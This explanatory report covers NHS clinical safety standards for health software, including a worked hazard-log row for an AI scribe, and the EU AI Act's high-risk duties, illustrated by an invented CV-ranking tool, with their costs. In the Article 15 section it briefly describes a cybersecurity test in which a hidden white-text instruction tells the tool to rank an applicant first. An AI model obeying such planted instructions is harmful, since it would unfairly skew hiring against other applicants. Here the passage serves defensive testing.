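The standards cover almost any product that provides electronic information for health or social care. Later guidance describes a narrower group of products, those that affect direct care in real time or close to it. Oskrochi (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, points out that the original text does not have this limit.

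Officers typically receive 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. Oskrochi argues that they also need clinical experience and confidence, because they may have to tell a senior manager to delay a launch.

No central body monitors whether hospitals comply. Makers face a stricter check if they sell through certain national contracts, mostly for general practice and pharmacies. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a supplier standard in effect since July 2026, requires these companies to have a safety officer and keep a hazard log covering each hazard from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. A national safety group reviews the documents before release.

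### Filling in one row of a hazard log

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS’s digital blind spot*, say that a letter about these tools from NHS England's chief clinical information officer showed how many clinicians did not know their legal duties. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the UK medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has since confirmed that some scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. For those scribes, DCB0129 and DCB0160 are probably the main safety check.

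If a doctor says "she should not have penicillin" and the scribe writes "she should have penicillin", a colleague who relies on the note could give the patient a drug that kills her. The opposite mistake, where "he is not allergic" becomes "he is allergic", usually does less harm because the patient gets a different antibiotic.

The safety officer rates the risk on a scale that combines severity and likelihood. The scale comes from *UK Core Hazard Log*, which covers a standard for exchanging health records. The NHS's *111 Referral Standard* uses the same scale for referrals from the urgent-care phone line.

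| Severity | Very low likelihood | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In severity, one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". A severe injury to one patient is "considerable" if the patient should recover soon. "Medium" likelihood means that the harm is possible, "low" that it will not happen on the great majority of occasions, and "very low" that the chance is negligible or nearly so. A risk rated 1 needs no further action, and a risk rated 2 is acceptable if reducing it further would cost more than it is worth. A risk rated 3 is acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. The organisation must reduce a risk rated 4, and a risk rated 5 is unacceptable.

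If a hazard can have several outcomes, the officer uses the highest rating. Penicillin might give the patient a brief rash (minor, medium, 2) or kill her (major, medium, 3), so this hazard starts with a rating of 3.

The hazard log in one NHS safety case report has 12 columns, including one for the owner of the remaining risk. The invented row below includes most of them and adds the evidence and a review date.

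| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The draft note drops "not" from an allergy statement |
| Possible causes | Noise in the room, or a model that loses the word when it shortens a sentence |
| Clinical impact | A colleague prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient, who dies |
| Existing control | The clinician reads and signs every note |
| First rating | Major, medium: 3 |
| New controls | The draft shows each allergy statement beside the exact words spoken, and the clinician confirms it. The scribe cannot edit the patient's allergy list, which the prescribing software checks. |
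| Evidence | No "not" lost in 3,000 recorded allergy statements, and a successful test of the prescribing warning |
| Remaining risk | Major, very low: 2 |
| Owner | Clinical director for outpatients |
| Review | In 12 months, and before any update to the scribe |
| Status | Controls in place, with monthly checks |

The controls reduce the likelihood of a death but not its severity. Lowering the likelihood from "medium" to "low" would leave the rating at 3, so the officer has to justify "very low". The scale's wording does not help much, because a fault in one note out of a thousand is absent on the great majority of occasions, but a busy hospital would see it often.

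The officer can support the rating with numbers. Suppose the clinics produce 40,000 notes a year, and 2,000 of them say that a patient should not have a particular drug. By the rule of three, 3,000 test statements without an error support an error rate below 0.1%, or at most two wrong drafts a year. If clinicians overlook one error in ten, they would sign a wrong note at most about once every five years, and the prescribing software should still catch the error if the allergy list is right. With only 300 error-free test statements, the limits would be 20 wrong drafts and two wrong signed notes a year.

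The one-in-ten figure is a guess until somebody measures it, and clinicians may read drafts less carefully once they trust the tool. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Accurx, which makes a scribe, says it reviews a random sample of notes every month and that clinicians sign off each one. These checks are useful for common errors, but in these clinics 100 random notes would contain only about five statements of the kind that matters here. The hospital should therefore look for those statements and check 100 of them a month against the recordings.

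The review date follows common practice. The *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, which the software maker Concentric offers its customers, requires a hazard analysis at least once a year. An update needs its own review and probably its own row in the hazard log, because a faulty update could make the scribe drop "not" in every clinic at once. Several patients could then die, so the severity is "catastrophic" and the rating is at least 3, even if the likelihood is very low.

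### How many technologies have a safety case

Nobody knew how far organisations followed the standards until Oskrochi sent freedom-of-information requests to all 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards in England. (Trusts run hospitals, ambulances and other services, and the boards plan and pay for local care.) By June 2025, 204 (85%) had replied, and 178 of those had said how many technologies they used, giving a total of 14,747. *Unfit for the future?*, a follow-up analysis by the same researchers, covers 211 replies, and BMJ Group gives its total as 14,848. Late replies probably explain the difference. Both totals count a product once for every organisation that uses it.

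Fewer organisations could say which technologies had safety cases, so each percentage has its own base:

| Safety cases on file | Share | Technologies with data |
|---|---|---|
| Both the maker's and the organisation's | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| Only the maker's | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| Only the organisation's | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

The average organisation had both safety cases for 35% of its technologies, twice the share across all technologies combined, so organisations with many technologies tended to do worse. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, and none of them had more than 50 technologies. Another 16 had no fully assured technologies.

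These figures measure paperwork rather than safety, since a technology with no safety case on file may still be harmless. Some of the safety cases that do exist may be worthless, as Oskrochi did not assess their quality and mentions some that were barely altered templates or copies from other organisations. The study also has no information on how risky each technology is, and it leaves out general practice and social care.

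The organisations also counted in different ways. One trust reported 1,115 technologies, while three others reported three each. A hospital trust is unlikely to have only three pieces of health software, so the true total is probably higher, and the share with safety cases may be lower.

Oskrochi is a paid clinical safety officer, and a co-author owns a consultancy that sells clinical safety services. The organisations themselves supplied the counts, so these interests affect the recommendations more than the figures.

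### About three days per technology

In the follow-up analysis, 163 of the 211 organisations that replied (77%) gave the hours their safety officers worked. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* reports a mean equivalent to 1.1 full-time officers per organisation and a median of 1.0. Trusts averaged 1.3 and care boards 0.4. Actual capacity is probably lower, because most officers also have other duties. In 11 organisations, a senior leader such as the chief nurse was the safety officer.

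Dividing 14,848 technologies by 211 organisations gives about 70 each. If a full-time officer works 220 days a year, 1.1 officers have 242 days, or about three and a half days per technology. This overstates the time available, because some of the 211 organisations gave no count. Those that gave one in the first study averaged 83 technologies, which leaves just under three days for each. Trusts have about 2.7 days per technology and care boards about 11.

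In that time, the officer has to write or update the safety case, review the hazard log, assess the maker's updates and investigate incidents. An average trust has 107 technologies and has not written its own safety case for about 84 of them. If each safety case takes ten days to write, which is a guess, the backlog would take up all of its officers' time for almost three years.

### Four causes and the proposed remedies

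The researchers identify four causes of low compliance, which make each other worse. Replies to the requests give examples of each:

- **Poor understanding.** One organisation thought the standards covered only its five main patient-record systems. Others refused to answer under exemptions meant for preventing crime or protecting health and safety.
- **Weak governance.** Some organisations had no central register of their clinical systems, so nobody there could say which ones needed a safety case.
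- **Ineffective processes.** One organisation did not ask suppliers for their DCB0129 documents when buying software. Another reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or when they were being developed further.
- **Too few dedicated staff.** Organisations treat the safety officer's work as an extra task for people who already have another job.

Digital Health's *Digital clinical safety in the UK* reports that officers themselves described similar problems in a 2024 survey, including too little capacity and a lack of support from senior leaders.

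The researchers propose four remedies. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers, would enforce the standards. NHS England would include compliance with them in the framework it uses to judge organisations. Safety officers would get a proper career path, with levels of competence. Organisations would also share good practice, common hazards and incidents.

Enforcement is necessary because the current system relies on organisations to police themselves. But an inspector who checks only whether a document exists would encourage organisations to copy more templates, and the standards provide no way to audit quality. Clinical safety officers also need time, but the NHS has to raise productivity by 2% a year, which makes it tempting to launch software quickly and assess it later.

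Sharing looks like the cheapest of the four. If 100 trusts use the same scribe, they could share one large test of whether it drops "not" and use their own staff's time to check what differs locally, such as whether their prescribing software checks the allergy list. The researchers want this kind of mix of central assessment and local risk management. Oskrochi also proposes a central database of makers' safety cases, preferably open to the public.

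### The case for tiered rules

The *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports on 11 focus groups that NHS England held with makers, care providers and safety officers between January and July 2025. All of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory. Tiers like those for medical devices also had wide support, with stricter rules for high-risk products and more flexibility elsewhere. Some participants said small, innovative companies find the standards especially hard to meet.

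The shortage of staff strengthens the case for tiers. Suppose 50 of an organisation's 70 technologies are low-risk and need only half a day each per year. That takes 25 of the 242 days and leaves nearly 11 days for each of the other 20, about three times as many as an equal split would give.

Deciding what counts as low-risk is difficult. Even a scribe that only writes notes could kill someone, as the example above shows. Makers who choose their own tier have an incentive to choose a low one. Medical devices already have a similar problem, since many makers of AI devices declare their own products Class I, the lowest class. A safety officer could instead do a short hazard analysis first and set the tier according to the worst credible outcome.

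A council of safety officers argued in 2024 that software that has run for years without trouble probably carries less risk. Oskrochi replies that faults can stay hidden for a long time. An error in one version of QRISK2, which estimates the risk of heart disease, went undiscovered for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. A fault in the national breast screening system lasted nine years and affected 122,000 women. These cases show that years without a known problem are not enough to establish that a system is safe, though they don't show that most old systems are dangerous. It would be sensible to start safety checks with old systems that can directly change a patient's treatment.

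### From "have regard to" to "must comply"

NHS England's public consultation on these questions closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. The consultation asked whether to introduce tiers, how to treat old systems and whether safety officers should have to be registered professionals.

NHS England divided the questions into those about the standards and those about the accompanying guidance and support. It expects changes to the standards to come mainly from the first group, which includes tiers and the safety officer's role. The question about AI is in the second group, along with those about protected time for officers and compliance. The new binding text might therefore contain little about AI, even though every focus group saw AI governance as a critical gap.

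Until July 2025, health and care bodies only had to "have regard to" the standards, meaning they had to take them seriously but could depart from them for good reason. Under the current law, bodies "must comply" with such standards, and since February 2026 the law can also bind IT suppliers. But NHS England says the weaker duty still applies to the current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160, and that future versions will probably use the new powers. So a missing safety case does not automatically break the law, although Oskrochi describes the standards as legal requirements. An organisation without a register of its software would still struggle to show that it had regard to the standards.

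### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its main conclusion is that a single approval before sale no longer suits products that change after release and perform differently from place to place.

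The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a staged authorisation, similar to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would first run under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation based on its results in real use. Monitoring would then continue for as long as the device is in service. The public could search for safety information about each device, including incidents.

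The Commission also wants a way for the MHRA to authorise planned changes in advance, similar to the US FDA's change control plans. HTN adds that makers could face fines for breaking the rules, and that the Commission wants a clearer definition of which software counts as a medical device. That definition matters for scribes because medical device regulation does not currently apply to the simplest ones.

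The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The Health Foundation did research for the Commission, and its head, Jennifer Dixon, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

The scribe example suggests how much staff time monitoring takes. If checking one allergy statement against a recording takes five minutes, checking 100 a month takes 100 hours a year, or about 13 working days. That is nearly four times what an average organisation's officers have for each technology, and it covers only one row of the hazard log. The Commission recommends that contracts between makers and care providers state which risk controls each side is responsible for. A hospital could use such a contract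 to require the supplier to do most of the checking, and have its own clinicians recheck a sample.

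## The EU AI Act: reliability requirements as law, and what they cost

The EU AI Act makes risk analysis, testing, record-keeping and monitoring compulsory for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The law entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for these systems do not apply yet. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028.

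A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act. Some systems on the high-risk list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if they only perform a narrow task, such as sorting files into folders. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, and ranking applicants normally involves profiling. In the invented example below, a company with 15 employees sells employers a tool that reads each application and ranks the applicants for a recruiter. Under the Act, the company is the provider and has most of the duties, while the employers are deployers.

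### Risks, data, documents and logs

The company starts with risk management (Article 9). It has to identify the foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep the analysis up to date throughout the tool's life. A hazard log would work well for this, and its main entry would be that the tool ranks suitable people too low because of their age, sex, ethnic origin or disability. The company also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter with 500 applications rejecting all but the top 20 unread. It must test the tool against measures and limits set in advance, and the remaining risk must be "acceptable". The Act leaves the company to choose the limits and decide what is acceptable.

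Under Article 10, the company records where its data came from, how people labelled them, and what it did to look for bias and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where the system will be used. Job applications to London banks, for example, would be poor data for a system used to hire nurses in Portugal. The Act sets no minimum size or maximum error rate for the data.

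It also doesn't define what counts as a correct answer. If the reference label is "this person was hired", the tool learns past recruiters' prejudices, and a test with the same labels won't reveal them. Labels from two recruiters who judge each application without seeing names or ages would be better.

To check for bias, the company needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Data protection law specially protects data on ethnic origin and health, though not on age. The 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which sets out when a provider may use specially protected data to find and correct bias. The use must be strictly necessary, and it is allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and must not give other parties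 access. These rules protect applicants, but the company may be unable to repeat the test on the same people when it releases a new version, and an outside reviewer apparently can't repeat it at all.

Before it sells the tool, the company must write technical documentation (Article 11) that describes the version, design, data, risk management and known limits, and includes test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The Act does not specify how to identify the version, so a name would meet the wording even without a hash of the weights.

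The tool must also log events automatically (Article 12), so that people can notice risks and monitor how it works. The Act sets minimum log contents for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, but not for hiring tools. The company could reasonably log the time, software version, application, rank and the recruiter's decision.

### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

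Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured (European Commission, *Article 15*).

Suppose the company tests its tool on 1,000 applications. Recruiters who read them all would interview 300 of the applicants, and the tool puts 270 of these on its shortlist:

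| Applicants worth interviewing | Number | On the tool's shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 240 | 222 (92.5%) |
| 50 and over | 60 | 48 (80.0%) |
| Total | 300 | 270 (90.0%) |

The gap between the age groups is 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 10.7, so it is probably real but could be anywhere from 2 to 23 points. The technical documentation has to give the accuracy for particular groups as well as the overall figure. But Article 15 does not say whether 90% is enough or whether a gap of 12.5 points is too large. A gap like this could break discrimination law, which already applies, but a provider can't read a pass mark from that either. (The table also leaves out unsuitable applicants. A tool that shortlisted everyone would score 100% on this measure.)

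To test robustness, the company could reformat the same applications, add spelling mistakes and reorder the sections, then count how many people drop off the shortlist. To test cybersecurity, it could add an instruction to rank the applicant first, in white text on a white background. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, calls for reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions and documented error rates. Two auditors might still ask for different tests. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that the law does not by itself specify how to carry out a robustness audit. The second paragraph of Article 15 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, only calls on the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

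### Managing the tool after release

A quality management system (Article 17) is a set of written procedures for running the whole programme. The procedures cover design, testing, data, incidents, changes and records, and assign responsibility for each. The system must be proportionate to the company's size, but the Act does not specify how many staff or pages that requires.

The company must keep its documentation for ten years after the tool goes on the market (Article 18), but under a separate article it may delete logs after as little as six months. An applicant who complains after a year might find a full description of how the company tested the tool but no record of how the tool ranked her. Article 18 also does not cover weights or test data, so a company could comply and still be unable to rerun the version that ranked her. It would be sensible to keep the logs, weights and test data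 for longer, where data protection law allows.

Article 43 sets out the assessment that a provider must complete before sale. The provider of a hiring tool does this assessment itself, and no outside body has to examine the result. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or the tool's purpose. If the tool keeps learning after release, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count, much as US device makers can update a model under an approved plan. Adding scores for video interviews would clearly require a new assessment. An unplanned retraining on this year's applications is harder to classify, because the provider would have to repeat most of the tests to find out whether it affects compliance.

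Finally, the company must have a plan for monitoring the tool after sale and must actively collect data on its performance (Article 72). The plan remains compulsory, but the Commission will no longer impose a template for it. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the amendment replaced the template with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, which is three months before the duty begins.

The Act does not say how large a decline should lead the company to act. The most important errors are also hard to detect, because an employer learns how well the people it interviewed performed but not how well the people it rejected would have. The company could ask customers to have a recruiter read 50 randomly chosen low-ranked applications each month without seeing the ranks. If the recruiter would have interviewed five of them, the tool is probably rejecting many suitable people.

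### Harmonised standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn these broad duties into specific steps. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. A standard becomes legally "harmonised" when the Commission accepts it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standards is voluntary, but a company that takes another route has to justify it.

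The first of these standards is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard covers governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, and is meant to help providers show they comply with Article 17.

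The European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which do not include Article 17, so a provider would need to check what the October decision covers. Whatever it covers, following EN 18286 is evidence of how a company manages its work. Like a well-kept hazard log, it gives no presumption that the ranking tool is accurate.

The other standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. All the standards except the one on quality management were still in development, including those on risk, data, accuracy and robustness. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows that the logging standard was a draft in July.

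In October 2025, the standards bodies took unusual steps to finish their drafts by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts would complete the six most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft goes well, the bodies can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. That saves time, but a company could then build its tests around a standard with known faults.

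There is also a dispute about how open the standards process should be. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) describes an inquiry in which one complaint asked for the committees' minutes and working documents to be public and for society's interests to be better represented. In November 2026, the Ombudswoman, who investigates EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency. Openness matters more here than for a standard on plugs because decisions about how to measure unfair treatment are partly political.

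Even a complete set of standards will probably not tell the company that 90% is enough. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says it may not be possible to set accuracy measures and limits for every high-risk system. It recommends that the standards specify how a provider chooses a limit and what evidence must support that choice. The brief also warns that existing international standards mostly protect the aims of the organisation using AI, while the Act is about harm to individuals. An employer may consider it a minor inefficiency if a tool overlooks good older applicants, as long as it finds enough good younger ones.

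### Why the dates moved

The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment delayed them by 16 months, and the duties for systems in products by 12 months. The main reasons were that the standards were late and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were being set up slowly. Lawmakers expected compliance to cost much more than necessary without those standards and authorities in place.

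The new dates are fixed, so the duties begin whether or not the standards are ready. EN 18286 was cited three months after its adoption. If the remaining standards are finished at the end of 2026 and take as long to be cited, companies will have about eight months to apply them.

The objection to the delay is that it leaves applicants without the Act's protection for another 16 months because others missed their deadlines. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement in November 2026. The delay is easier to defend for robustness testing than for record-keeping. A company can't easily guess which tests a future standard will require, but it can keep signed test reports, log the software version and store its documents without a standard. Lawmakers could have introduced these record-keeping duties on time.

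The rule for systems already on sale is probably a bigger problem. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its tool before the duties start, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design, when all the duties apply. Cooley, another law firm, adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

So a company that releases its ranking tool in November 2027 has a strong reason never to improve it significantly, even as job titles, qualifications and the way people write applications change. US device makers had a similar incentive before they could get changes approved in advance. EU lawmakers could have avoided this incentive by setting a compliance deadline for all older systems, not just those meant for public authorities.

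### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates come from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, led for the Commission in 2021, before the Act took its final form. The researchers estimated how long each task would take and multiplied the hours by typical wages. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, they reached these figures:

| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
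| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. A company with no quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

The Commission used lower figures when it proposed the law in April 2021, partly because it expected companies to do some of the work anyway. It estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on an average system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. It counted human oversight separately, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the organisation using the system.

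The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, used the study to argue in July 2021 that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It said a business with turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, roughly the highest set-up cost of a quality system plus a year's maintenance. CEPS replied that the Center had misread its work. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which are a small share of all AI, and only if the company did none of the required work already. Many companies also have a quality system they can extend.

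CEPS was right about the €31 billion, but the critics had a point about small companies, which are the least likely to have a quality system. The study's estimates for individual tasks may also be too low. In the example, two recruiters each judge 1,000 applications. At six minutes per application and €40 an hour, this takes 200 hours and costs €8,000. That is almost three times the estimate for training data, and it covers only the test set.

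In *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, Mills (2026) attributes a cost estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems to the Commission. The 2021 total falls within this range, so the two figures may not be independent. Nobody can yet measure the cost of full compliance because the duties have not started.

### Why small firms pay more per system

Writing the first documentation and building the logging software are mostly one-off costs. Monitoring, human oversight, updating documents and maintaining the quality system cost money every year, and a substantial modification brings back much of the testing. The cost of the quality system depends only loosely on how many products a company sells. If one system serves them all, the 2021 estimates give these costs per product:

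| Quality system cost per product | Company with 1 product | Company with 20 products |
|---|---|---|
| Setting it up, once | €193,000 to €330,000 | €9,650 to €16,500 |
| Maintaining it, each year | €71,400 | €3,570 |
| Total over five years | €550,000 to €687,000 | €27,500 to €34,350 |

The difference is exaggerated, because 20 products need more management than one, and a company with 15 employees can run a simpler system than a large one. The 2026 amendment also lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality system, which was originally limited to companies with fewer than ten employees, and simpler technical documentation. The 2021 figures include neither change, so they probably overstate what the example company would pay for its quality system.

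But simpler forms don't make the testing cheaper, because to measure the gap between age groups, the company needs as many older applicants in its test as a large competitor does. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* similarly notes that the easier route leaves many of the substantive requirements in place. Like NHS trusts that use the same scribe, small companies could share the cost of one large test, perhaps through a trade association, and have an independent body run all their tools on it.

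Fines give a small company little reason to spend this money. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. If the example company has a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine is €60,000, less than a third of the lowest 2021 estimate for setting up a quality system. But the authorities can order a tool off the market, which could put a company with only one product out of business.
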